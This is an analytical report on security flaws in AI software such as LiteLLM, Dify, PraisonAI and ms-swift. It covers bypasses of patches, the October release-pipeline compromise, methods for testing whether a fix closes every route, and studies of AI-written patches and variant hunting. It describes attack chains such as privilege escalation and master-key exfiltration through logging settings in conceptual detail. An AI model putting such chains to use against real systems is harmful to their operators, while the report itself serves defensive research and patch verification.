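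Dify uses PDFium, the PDF reader from Google's Chromium browser project, to extract text from uploaded documents. Until 21 December 2025, Dify included a version with a memory flaw, CVE-2024-5846, that had been public since 11 June 2024. Any user could have triggered the flaw by uploading a malicious PDF and previewing it. This could have corrupted memory on the server and possibly given the attacker control of it, though Shani and Zaban did not report carrying out such an attack on Dify.

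This case supports the argument for patching first. The fix had existed for a year and a half, and nobody needed to find a variant or redesign anything. Dify's developers updated the component a week after Zafran's first report, although nothing connects the two events. Shani and Zaban also recommended running such parsers in a sandbox. Chrome does this with its PDF code because its developers expect the code to have flaws. A server that runs the same code without a sandbox depends entirely on timely updates, and Dify's component was out of date.

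### LiteLLM: commands that any key holder could start

LiteLLM supports MCP and, as in Langflow, the settings for a tool server can name a command for the gateway to run. Two endpoints let users test those settings before saving them. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, both accepted any valid LiteLLM key, including the restricted keys that ordinary staff use to call models, and ran the command without checking the user's role. Version 1.83.7, released in April 2026, limited both endpoints to administrators.

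Unlike Langflow's code validator, these endpoints had to keep running commands, because testing a tool server requires starting it. The developers also restricted the commands to a list of permitted programs. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) quotes the developers' comment beside that list, which acknowledges that several of the permitted programs can run arbitrary code. They accepted the risk because only administrators could reach the feature. The security of the host and every model key stored on it therefore depended on nobody else becoming an administrator.

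CISA added the flaw to KEV in June. By then, Horizon3.ai had confirmed that attackers might not need a key if they combined it with CVE-2026-48710, an authentication flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses. Help Net Security reported that 1.83.7 also updated Starlette. LiteLLM said that 1.84.0 fixed the authentication bypass and was followed by further hardening. It also said that the bypass worked only under three conditions. Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

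In November 2026 the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported that researchers at the security company TrendAI had bypassed a LiteLLM patch in less than a second. They had reported the original flaw, and saw from the version history that the developers had used AI to write the fix. TrendAI attributes the failure to language models' tendency to choose common, well-documented remedies, which may stop one attack but leave the underlying weakness. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, from 1Password, also found that models wrote complete fixes less often than its researchers had expected.

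Elektroniktidningen names the flaw as CVE-2026-42271 in a passage about attacks on TrendAI's decoy servers. It doesn't give the patch's version number or explain how the bypass worked, so the identification is likely but not certain. There is also no comparison with patches that people wrote. Developers working without AI have left routes open in the same way, so the bypass alone is not enough to conclude that AI caused the mistake.

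TrendAI also examined 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that 65%, or about 2,900, ran a version older than the patch. Even a perfect patch would not have protected these servers, because they had not been upgraded. The other 1,560 or so had been upgraded but were still not fully protected, and only a better patch could have helped them. Getting people to upgrade would therefore have helped more of these organisations than improving the patch. The scan covers only servers exposed to the internet, whose owners may be less careful than most.

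### A new route after each patch

The most detailed evidence on recurrence comes from STAR Labs, a security company that prepared to attack LiteLLM at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks, held in Berlin in May 2026. Under the contest rules, each team got an ordinary user's key and a default installation. STAR Labs built a complete attack ending in code execution on one version. The developers then closed part of that route, and STAR Labs found another way to attack the next version it examined.

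| Version and release date | Main missing check | Change that ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3, 17 March | With a non-default setting, the gateway treated callers as administrators when its database failed | Fix to the code that ran prompt templates; contest rules also excluded the setting |
| 1.83.7, 19 April | Users could change their own role | Limit on which fields users may edit |
| 1.83.10, 28 April | An onboarding endpoint gave out keys without a login, and team leaders could invite full administrators | Session check during onboarding |
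| 1.83.14, 2 May | A user's saved logging settings could refer to the gateway's master key | Rejection of such references when the user saves them |

The last three attacks all reached the MCP feature that starts commands. Version 1.83.7 restricted the test endpoints to administrators, but it also let any user become an administrator. TrendAI may or may not have bypassed the fix this way, but the flaw shows that a correct role check can't protect an endpoint if the code that assigns roles is flawed.

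Each of these fixes closed the step it targeted, and STAR Labs did not report that any of them failed. But an equivalent attack then succeeded by another route, usually within days. The attacks on new versions ended between about four and nine days after each version's release.

The developers also left an earlier weakness in place. A LiteLLM key can carry a list of extra parts of the gateway that it may use, and only administrators should be able to set that list. The gateway checked the list in its usual place in a request but not in a free-form field. The attacks on 1.83.7 and 1.83.10 both began with this weakness. STAR Labs discovered it while reading the patch for the template flaw, and found it unchanged in 1.83.14.

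The attack on LiteLLM 1.83.14 is the best example of a fix that was too narrow. LiteLLM lets administrators write a reference to a secret in place of the secret, and the gateway looks up the real value when it needs it. On 13 April the developers blocked these references in the logging settings of incoming requests, but not in settings that a user saved with a key for later use. A user could still save a reference to the gateway's master key, and the gateway would look up the master key and send it to a logging service the user chose. Code that resolved these references was scattered through the product, and STAR Labs argued for rejecting them when users save them.

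The developers added that rejection to the validator for logging settings. The contest build, released on 8 May, did not include this change, and STAR Labs' attack still obtained the master key there. A registration limit kept the team out of the contest, so it never used the attack.

With a sandbox around the MCP commands, the intruder in the attacks on 1.83.7 and 1.83.10 would still have become an administrator of the gateway but would not have controlled the machine it runs on. The sandbox would have done little against the theft of the master key, which gives complete control of the gateway before any command runs. To prevent that theft, the gateway would need a single function for looking up secrets, which must refuse any reference that did not come from an administrator.

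STAR Labs is a skilled team working towards a prize, and an ordinary attacker might have given up after the second patch. The team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to scan the code and compare patches, though its researchers still had to combine the findings into an attack. LiteLLM's login, onboarding and logging code was also changing rapidly at the time, which may have produced an unusual number of openings. Even so, all the routes the team used were in the code before the developers closed any of them, as people who want a wider search after each report would expect.

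### LiteLLM's other flaws, sorted by cause

CVE-2026-35029 has the same cause as CVE-2026-42271: the endpoint did not check the caller's role. This endpoint changes the gateway's configuration while it runs. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, even users with read-only access could use it to read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway load outside code. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.0, at the end of March. The test endpoints lacked a role check until 1.83.7, so either nobody looked for other administrative functions with the same flaw, or the search took three more weeks.

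CVE-2026-59823 let any user tell the gateway to send a model request to any server they chose, and the gateway attached the organisation's provider key. Check Point, the security company that reported both this flaw and the configuration flaw, recommended version 1.83.9 or later. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives it a score of only 5.3, against 8.7 for the configuration flaw, but a thief with the key could run up bills on the organisation's account without using the gateway again. The master key leak that STAR Labs found is a similar flaw, because there too the user chose the destination and the gateway supplied the secret.

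CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection, a flaw that lets text from a request become part of a database command. It was in the code that checks LiteLLM keys, so attackers did not need a valid key. They were exploiting it within 36 hours of disclosure (SC Media, *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*). LiteLLM had released the fix before publishing the advisory, and a patch applied promptly fully resolves this kind of flaw.

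| Cause | Flaws | Was a patch enough? | Design property that would have stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role check on an administrative function | CVE-2026-35029, CVE-2026-42271 | For 35029, apparently. For 42271, not if TrendAI's bypass concerns it | Administrative functions closed by default; a sandbox for MCP commands |
| User chooses where the gateway sends a secret | CVE-2026-59823, master-key leak | For the reported routes, but not for keys already stolen | One function that sends keys only to addresses an administrator approved |
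| Request text becomes part of a database command | CVE-2026-42208 | Yes | A database account with fewer rights would have limited the damage |
| Framework misjudges whether a caller has logged in | CVE-2026-48710 | Yes, from 1.84.0 | Management functions unreachable from the internet |

These are ordinary web-security mistakes, which Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck described to Infosecurity Magazine as "familiar application security failures". Check Point advised organisations to test whether limited accounts really are limited instead of trusting the configured roles, which is good advice for operators who cannot change the design.

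### What redaction would have changed

Telemetry can leak private data because of where it is sent or what it contains. In Dify's tracing flaw and the leak of LiteLLM's master key, an attacker controlled the destination. Masking passwords would not have helped Dify's customers much, since the conversations themselves were the private data.

LiteLLM has also put secrets into logs without any attacker being involved. In March 2026 it reported that a custom guardrail (a filter that an organisation adds to check requests) could cause the gateway to log complete request headers, including API keys in plain text. Administrators could see them in the spending logs, as could anyone with access to the organisation's traces. The company could not say how long this had gone on.

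Later changes made the design somewhat safer. According to its release notes, LiteLLM *v1.98.0* switched to an allowlist for the metadata sent to Langfuse, a monitoring service, so the gateway now sends only approved fields. In the reported test, this cut the number of fields from 52 to 38. The switch broke any saved dashboard or alert that relied on the removed fields, a small example of how redesign can disrupt users.

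Masking can go wrong too. In August, LiteLLM's developers began passing records of failed model requests through an existing function that masks credentials. The way the function copied them roughly doubled the data with each retry. In September, when a model provider and a cache server failed at the same time, one customer's processes ran out of memory and stopped dozens of times, and one reached 61 GB. This bug is no argument against masking, but it shows that adding redaction to old code carries risk.

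The release compromise of 21 October is the most serious case. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes the software. They used the GitHub accounts of three engineers, apparently with stolen access tokens. They changed the pipeline and started the release from one account, approved it from another, and deleted records of what had happened from the third.

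LiteLLM found an unfamiliar account on an internal gateway that it had exposed to the internet. It believed that the attacker had entered there and taken the engineers' tokens from the gateway's logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, so a gateway that logged response bodies could store the token. The company suspected that a recently patched flaw had let the attacker in but had not confirmed it.

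That was the company's explanation on the first day. LiteLLM later warned that some of its assumptions from that day were inaccurate or incomplete, and said its 23 October post was the authoritative account. The theft from the logs is therefore plausible but less certain than the March leak.

If the reconstruction is right, redaction could have stopped the attack at one step by removing engineers' tokens from the logs before an intruder read them. But it would have had to recognise a GitHub token in the middle of a response, where no header name identifies it. The allowlist in 1.98.0 would not have helped, because it covers descriptive data and not responses. Not storing response bodies would have been safer, but it would have made faults harder to investigate.

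Redaction would not have kept the intruder away from the model keys stored in the gateway, and masking new log entries does not protect tokens already logged. The underlying problem was that a token for everyday work could also be used to publish a release. The pipeline required a second engineer's approval, which assumes that an attacker cannot easily obtain two engineers' credentials. That assumption fails if every engineer's token passes through the same log.

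LiteLLM had already redesigned this pipeline once. After attackers published malicious versions in March, the company added isolated build environments and stronger security gates, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, the redesigned pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release, 1.107.0. The new design defended against outsiders tampering with the process, but the October attacker used insiders' credentials. Advocates of redesign expect this kind of failure at a new boundary, but people who installed 1.107.0 were no better off than those who installed the malicious versions in March.

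### Why upgrading does not undo a theft

The malicious LiteLLM package was available on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, for an hour and 44 minutes, and the malicious container images were available for just over two and a half hours. The package contained code that ran whenever Python started on the affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM, and collected cloud credentials, access keys and saved browser logins. The images included those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so some victims were compromised because their systems fetched new versions automatically. This is a real drawback of upgrading at once, but the malicious versions were available for only a few hours, whereas TrendAI found thousands of servers running versions that were months old.

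Replacing the bad version stops further collection but does not invalidate the stolen keys. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, Wiz saw the attacker begin testing, among other things, whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models. Ilyas Makari of the security company Aikido advised everyone who had installed 1.107.0 to treat their credentials as compromised and replace them. Stolen data also stays valuable for a long time. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

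The same holds for the flaws that leaked keys without any malware. An organisation that upgraded LiteLLM to close CVE-2026-59823 still has to replace any provider key that a user might have redirected, and a Dify customer cannot take back a conversation sent to someone else's monitoring account. Short-lived credentials limit the damage because a stolen one soon stops working. Since mid-November LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. That would not have stopped the October release, because the pipeline itself signed it.

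According to its list of announcements, LiteLLM has also, since 12 November, offered a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public sees them. The company's reason is that AI agents can turn a published patch into a working attack before users have upgraded. STAR Labs' experience supports this, since its team read each patch to look for another way in. Organisations outside the registry will wait longer for those fixes, and anyone inside it can still study the changes.

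## Tests of whether a patch holds on every route

STAR Labs kept finding ways back into LiteLLM partly by reading each patch and looking for code it had left unchanged. Developers can run the same search before they ship a fix, but a common check is to replay the published attack against the new version and mark the flaw as closed if the attack fails. This shows that the reported route is closed, but attackers may still be able to break the same security rule through another route.

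### Two routes into PraisonAI

Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, applied both kinds of check to the same software. The main case is PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents. PraisonAI can load extra tools (functions an agent may call) from a Python file in its working folder, and loading that file runs its code. The rule is that PraisonAI must not load such local code unless the operator has opted in.

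After CVE-2026-40287, PraisonAI's developers put the loading behind an opt-in setting in two source files but missed a third place that does the same loading, the code that lets a template replace a tool. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), PraisonAI uses that code every time it runs one of its packaged workflows, and a network request could trigger it. The advisory for this second flaw is catalogued as a bypass of the first patch.

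Garware planted a harmless file and tried to get PraisonAI to load it with the opt-in setting off. One probe used the reported route, and another went through the template code, which Garware had found by reading the source. Rewording the original attack would only have tested the same route again.

| PraisonAI version | Reported route | Template route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
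| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Anyone who only replayed the original attack would have called 4.6.31 fixed.

The advisories for CVE-2026-40287, in the first row, give 4.5.139 as the release that fixed it. Garware opened the published packages and found that the opt-in setting was missing from that version but present in 4.5.140. As with Langflow 1.8.2, someone who installed exactly the recommended version would have stayed exposed.

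### Why a blocked attack needs a control

A forbidden file can fail to load even if the patch doesn't work, because the upgrade broke the loader and it now rejects every file, or because the tester pointed the probe at the wrong folder. Garware therefore paired each probe with a positive control, an authorized action at the same place that has to succeed in the same run. For PraisonAI, the control was to turn on the opt-in setting and confirm that the file loaded. This also showed that the probe was reaching the code it was supposed to test.

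If the control fails, the verdict is "inconclusive", whatever the probe did. If the control works and the forbidden action happens, the verdict is "violation". If the control works and nothing forbidden happens, the verdict is "no violation observed", which covers only that probe, version and configuration. The scheme is deliberately cautious, so a control that fails for an unrelated reason can hide a real violation.

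Garware then sabotaged the test program to see whether it could produce a false all-clear. Of 14 scenarios, two were healthy runs, one on a vulnerable version and one on a patched version. Ten introduced a fault, such as a failing control, a crashed process or the wrong version number, and the program reported all ten as inconclusive. The other two kept a marker file from an earlier run, which a test could mistake for a new violation. The program classified both correctly because each run writes its own random token into the marker. Similar checks on Agno, another agent framework, had shown that a marker with a fixed name would produce a false violation.

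### A third route that both probes missed

Version 4.6.32 passed both of Garware's probes, but PraisonAI still broke the rule. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes the 4.6.32 change as a "chokepoint refactor" that put the opt-in check in front of the template code. The change left out two places in the file that generates agents where PraisonAI executes a Python module named in a configuration file, and these stayed unguarded until 4.6.40.

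GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists the flaw as the last in a series, after fixes in 4.5.128, 4.5.139 and 4.6.32. The first two fixes changed the same file. Garware knew about this last route but built no probe for it and described it as unpatched, although GitLab's entry, dated 29 May 2026, already gave 4.6.40 as the fixed version.

So testing two routes is better than testing one, but it can still miss a third. All the missed places load a Python file and run it. Searching the whole codebase for that operation after the first report would probably have found them all, assuming the code was already there, as the affected version ranges suggest. The code described as a chokepoint was not one, because other code in PraisonAI could also load tool files.

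### Five patches that held

Garware also rebuilt five other disclosed flaws and tested the versions before and after each fix.

| Component | Rule | Violation in | No violation observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, data calculations (CVE-2026-54769) | An expression written by the model must not reach Python's built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, file tools (CVE-2026-50181) | Reads and writes stay in the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
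| Langroid, starting tools (CVE-2026-54771) | Only an authorized sender can start a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools (CVE-2026-76832) | Reads stay in the chosen folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer (CVE-2026-37007) | Writes stay in the chosen folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

Langroid and CrewAI are also frameworks for building agents. All five fixes held, which is mild support for patching, but the tests only varied the attacker's input on the reported route and did not try a second one. Garware also chose flaws that had a vulnerable version and a later one to compare, which favours flaws that somebody had managed to fix, so the result does not show how often patches succeed in general.

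The CrewAI case is another example of misleading version data. The official record lists a code change but no fixed version, and third-party databases inferred that anything after a 1.10.2 pre-release was safe. The later version 1.11.0 was still vulnerable.

The Langroid calculation flaw is a harder case for deciding whether a fix failed. Langroid has a default mode that filters expressions and a trusted mode that does not. Two earlier patches had strengthened the default filter, and Garware found the same exposure in trusted mode in older releases. Garware does not count this as a failure of those patches, because they never covered trusted mode, but the later advisory's title calls the problem an "incomplete" mitigation. Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on which configurations the fix was supposed to cover.

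The study is a pilot. Garware picked the sample by hand, and replay and a second route gave different results at the same version in only one case, so the study can't show how common such cases are. The PraisonAI probes called the loading functions directly and did not reproduce an attack over the network, although Garware ran two of the Langroid flaws through the framework's normal message handling. Nobody else has reproduced the results. Garware had reported one of the Langroid flaws, the one in the file tools, and used it only for calibration.

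Garware left out one case that looked like a failed patch, which suggests he or she was not looking for failures. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents, the function named in an advisory was identical in the last vulnerable version and the supposedly fixed one. Garware excluded the case because the developers might have made the repair elsewhere in the code.

### Patches written by AI

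PraisonAI's developers missed routes that a search might have found. AI models now write some patches, and TrendAI blamed this for the failure of the LiteLLM fix it bypassed. In August 2026 Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password-manager company 1Password, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six flaws that became public between March and May 2026. The flaws were recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

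The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ messaging system, Spring AI (which connects Java programs to AI models) and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Only the last two are AI software. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths, so the sample is deliberately harder than average.

Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, 20 for every combination of three working conditions and nine prompts. In one condition the model had a single try, in another it could check its work and revise, and in the third it explored freely. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. This produced 6,480 patches, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

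| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one route open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The first two figures are from 1Password and the others from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. About half the patches left a route open, as PraisonAI's did, while new flaws were much rarer.

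Some of the successful patches may not last either. More than a third of them blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, both models often kept an unsafe evaluator (code that runs an expression as a small program) and escaped certain characters in user input so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. The sound fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. By 1Password's count, only 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

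The model's clean-fix rate depended heavily on whether the information it was given was correct. With wrong information, the rate was 15%. With correct information, it was 31% according to 1Password's current post, though TechRadar reported 65% in August. 1Password revised the paper in October, and the two figures may not count the same thing. On either figure, an organisation that gives a model a bug report with the wrong diagnosis should expect a bad patch.

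### How far to trust the 26%

The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and the researchers averaged the grades. Davi Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) collects the paper's own evidence against this method. Its tone is hostile and its accusation of deliberate deception goes well beyond the evidence, but the figures matter. The automatic grade agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

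The Linux flaw shows how a grader can go wrong. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained a small arithmetic error, which they corrected in the next change. Of the 783 patches for this flaw, 248 reintroduced the error. The graders had been told to treat the first fix as correct, and they caught 24 of the 248. Even if all the other 224 had counted as clean fixes, this mistake would have inflated the 26% rate of clean fixes by less than four points. The paper also found that many Chrome patches moved the flaw to another part of the code and that the graders scored many of those as clean. The true rate on these six flaws is therefore probably somewhat lower than 26%.

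The paper also makes no comparison with people. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also reports arithmetic errors, incorrect diagrams and a claim of little prior work that ignores a substantial literature. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, a security company that published its own critique of the paper. Trail of Bits was also OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the paper criticised, so both sides have interests in the dispute.

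Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared AI patches with human developers' patches for ordinary bugs. They had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, repair more than 20,000 reported problems, few of them about security, in Python projects. Its patches introduced 135 new vulnerabilities, against 12 in the developers' own patches for the same problems. On a smaller set, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and developers two. New vulnerabilities were more common in patches that changed more files. A patch that restores a rule on every route often has to change more code, so it may also be more likely to introduce a vulnerability.

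The researchers read the patches and found that the models often repaired the route in the example attack but missed a parallel one. This is the best-supported conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the grades. When 1Password asked the laboratories for comment, Anthropic advised verifying patches by running them, with experts as the final reviewers.

### LiLCVE: several attacks for each flaw

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, judged patches by running them. Five researchers selected 116 vulnerabilities for a benchmark called LiLCVE from 2,888 in 230 components listed by Huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software. In 41 of the 116, the attack works only if a language model takes part, for instance by writing a malicious database query that the application then runs. The other 75 are in software built around models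 but can be exploited without one.

For each flaw, the team took the known attack and built variants with the same root cause, for a total of 429 security tests. It also added 411 tests of normal functions. These serve a similar purpose to Garware's positive control, because a patch that blocks everything will fail them. A patch counts as a repair only if it passes every test of both kinds.

Five repair agents, each run with four models, repaired on average 25.8% of the flaws that involve a model and about 36.6% of the others. All 20 combinations repaired a smaller share of the flaws that involve a model. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 41% of them and 60% of the others. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% and 56%, so the difficulty may shrink as models improve. Two of the published totals for the agent Aider look as if they have been swapped, which doesn't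 affect the averages.

The type of flaw made more difference. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in which the application runs code or an expression that its model wrote. These flaws usually end in one recognisable sink. Seven other flaws involve database queries written by the model, and seven involve actions the model takes through tools. No combination repaired more than two in either group. With so few cases, one more repair would change the percentages a lot.

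Among the 571 failed attempts, 219 patches kept the program working but left at least one attack possible. Another 120 blocked the attacks and broke something else. Two of the failures show what went wrong:

- In LlamaIndex, a model could write a database command that created files on the server. The agent's patch searched the query for dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries containing a name like "attach". The developers had used the database's own permission system to refuse the operation itself.
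- In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, HTML written by the model could run as code in a user's browser. The agent cleaned messages in the usual processing step and stopped three attacks, but messages in another format skipped that step. The developers cleaned everything at the last point before display, which every message has to pass.

In both cases the developers had enforced the rule at the sink, which is the study's strongest practical lesson. Enforcing it there took more work. The median official fix changed 43 lines for flaws that involve a model and 14 for other flaws.

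LiLCVE kept an attack variant only if the official fix stopped it. A test of PraisonAI 4.6.31 built this way would have discarded the template route, because the official fix had missed it. *P2Patch* (2026), which uses working attacks to help repair flaws, has the same limitation. Its strict score requires a patch to block every confirmed route that the official fix closes, which meant eight routes for one command-injection flaw in the Java library plexus-utils. Both methods can show that a new patch is worse than the official one, but not that the official patch is incomplete.

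### A practical test for a fix

A team can combine these methods to check whether its own patch is complete. The first step is to write down the rule the patch should enforce, including who it applies to and in which configurations. A useful rule for Langflow in March 2025 would have been "On a default installation, nobody without an account can run code." A test with logins turned on would have passed, but a test of the default installation would probably have exposed the problem with automatic login.

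The next step is to list the routes by finding every place in the code that performs the dangerous operation (the sink) and tracing back from each to the inputs an outsider controls. This is better than starting from the reported attack, which leads back to the code the developers have just fixed. For PraisonAI, the sinks would be every place that loads and runs a Python file. The list should also include old settings, background jobs and configuration files.

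Each route then needs an attack that should fail and an authorized action that should succeed. It also helps to run the same attack on the old version, where it should work, because an attack that fails on vulnerable software can't show that the patch works. The tests should use the package that customers will download, since both PraisonAI 4.5.139 and Langflow 1.8.2 lacked the fix that their users expected. If a result is inconclusive, that route needs more work.

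Tests should check what the software does and leave developers free to choose the fix. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), an evaluation of five models, originally included five security tests that rejected valid repairs because the repairs differed from what the test writers expected. Correcting those tests raised the models' success rates by three to seven percentage points.

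None of these studies measured how long this work takes people, and 1Password's figures of $2.11 and $2.81 per patch leave out the cost of confirming that the patch is complete. For a sink with three or four callers, the work may take an afternoon. For a large platform where hundreds of endpoints can read customers' files, the list of routes may never be finished, and putting the check in the one function that reads files could take less work.

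LiteLLM shows a limit of the method. Testing the two endpoints repaired in version 1.83.7 with an ordinary key would have found no violation, but STAR Labs got in by first becoming an administrator. A tester would also have had to list every way of gaining that role. A list can also go out of date when someone adds a feature. Developers can reduce that problem by making the build fail whenever someone adds a new call to the sink without a test, but this helps only with sinks they already know about.

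## The same flaw across AI projects

Developers who patch a flaw can search the rest of their own code for the same mistake. Maintainers of similar products may have made it too, but they will hear about the patch only if they happen to be watching. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how often AI projects share a mistake, and whether a published flaw in one project can help someone find variants of it in others.

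### Four patterns in 18 projects

The researchers' term "AI infra" covers both AI platforms and software for training models. They collected 688 such projects from GitHub and 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024, all from just 18 of the projects. For 232 of the vulnerabilities, public sources gave enough detail to show how an attacker triggers the flaw. The researchers wanted that detail because two flaws can share a broad label such as "injection" and have little else in common.

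They then grouped the flaws by type and by the job the surrounding code does. These were the strongest patterns that crossed projects:

| Pattern | Flaws | Projects | Rule that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion in servers that run models | 16 | 4 | A limit on what one request may use up |
| Access-control bypass | 13 | 4 | A check that the caller may do this |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 | A limit on which addresses the server will contact |
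| Unsafe model loading | 9 | 5 | A model file must not be able to run code |

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets the server to fetch an address the outsider chooses, often that of an internal system only the server can reach. AI platforms routinely fetch web pages, documents and models, which probably explains why this pattern appeared in more projects than any other. Resource exhaustion averaged four flaws per project, so it looks more like a mistake that a few teams kept repeating.

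The four patterns account for at most 49 of the 232 flaws, about a fifth. That supports the claim that some mistakes recur across AI projects, but not that most do. The 18 projects are probably the ones researchers examine most, so the same flaws may exist undiscovered in the other 670.

Projects repeat each other's mistakes partly because they do the same jobs. Dong and colleagues compared seven frameworks for training models and found that at least six had features such as code for resuming an interrupted run and support for the vLLM model server. They identified these features from file and folder names, so the result shows that the frameworks have similar purposes, not that their code is similar. The number of projects that could repeat a mistake is also growing. Their collection includes 124 projects that started in 2023, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026.

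### From LLaMA-Factory to ms-swift

LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift let users adapt an existing model through a web page. The user can name an adapter, a small add-on that changes how the model behaves, and the software fetches it, possibly from a public model-sharing site. Adapter files in an older format can contain code as well as numbers, and opening such a file runs the code. Both projects open these files with PyTorch, a library that has an option to load only the numbers.

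LLaMA-Factory did not use that option for one of the adapter's files. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (27 June 2025) gives this as the root cause of a flaw that let attackers run code on the server by supplying a malicious path through the web page. Debian's *CVE-2025-53002* lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.9.4.

The two projects pass the path to the loading function in different ways. In LLaMA-Factory, according to OSV, the web page's code passes it as an ordinary parameter. The ms-swift web page builds a command line that includes the path and has the operating system run it, which starts a separate program that opens the file. An analysis that follows function calls from input to sink can't trace the path beyond the command line. LLaMA-Factory's patch would not have worked in ms-swift either, although both projects broke the same rule at the same sink.

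The ms-swift advisory, carried in GitLab's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025), is dated 31 July, about five weeks after LLaMA-Factory's, and covers versions before 3.7. Wiz's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* credits the discovery to TencentAISec, and Dong and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, credit it to their search tool, InfraScope. The version they evaluated runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model released months after the advisory, so either an earlier version found the flaw or the tool rediscovered a known one. Either way, the pair is a good example of a variant but weaker evidence that the tool finds new ones.

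The ms-swift flaw could be exploited only with PyTorch versions older than 2.6, but ms-swift accepted any version from 2.0 onwards. From version 2.6, PyTorch loads only the numbers by default, which protected some ms-swift users before anyone reported the flaw. File formats that cannot hold instructions give stronger protection.

The same command line had a second flaw, listed by GitLab as CVE-2025-41419, which let text from the web page add extra commands. The reporter proposed passing each value to the program separately. That would stop the extra commands but still deliver a malicious path to the loading function. Safer loading alone would not stop the extra commands. A maintainer who checked ms-swift only for LLaMA-Factory's mistake would have missed the second flaw.

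Dong and colleagues also report more than 17 SQL injection variants in one project, LlamaIndex, which has a separate module for each kind of database. Each module writes its own command for deleting a document. In two of the published flaws, CVE-2025-1793 in the Couchbase module and CVE-2025-1750 in the DuckDB module, the module puts the document's identifier straight into the text of that command. Fixing the Couchbase module does not fix the DuckDB module. Databases differ too much for one function to write every command, but a single test that every module has to pass could check that identifiers stay out of the command text.

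### Searching from a known flaw

InfraScope starts with a published flaw and a project that may contain a variant of it. A language model describes the flaw in general terms, including where the attacker's input enters, what it passes through, which check is missing, and what the attack assumes (for example, that files may come from strangers). The tool also sorts the project's files by what they do, such as loading models or running a web page. A conventional analysis program maps which parts of the project call which.

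It then reads the parts of the target that do the same job as the flawed code, then the parts directly connected to them, then everything else. It keeps notes on the files it has finished and the ideas it has rejected, so it does not start again when the model's working memory fills up. A separate agent checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where it can, tests it in an isolated container.

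Dong and colleagues tried this with eight known flaws and 20 target projects, including Dify and Langflow. They compared InfraScope with Claude Code and Vulnhalla. Claude Code apparently ran on the same DeepSeek model as InfraScope, not on Claude. Vulnhalla uses a model to filter the warnings of a conventional code scanner. The last column shows tokens, the chunks of text a model processes, which are a rough measure of cost.

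| Tool | Flaws reported | Real | False alarms | Share real | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 7 | 77% | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 | 39% | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 | 38% | 15 million |

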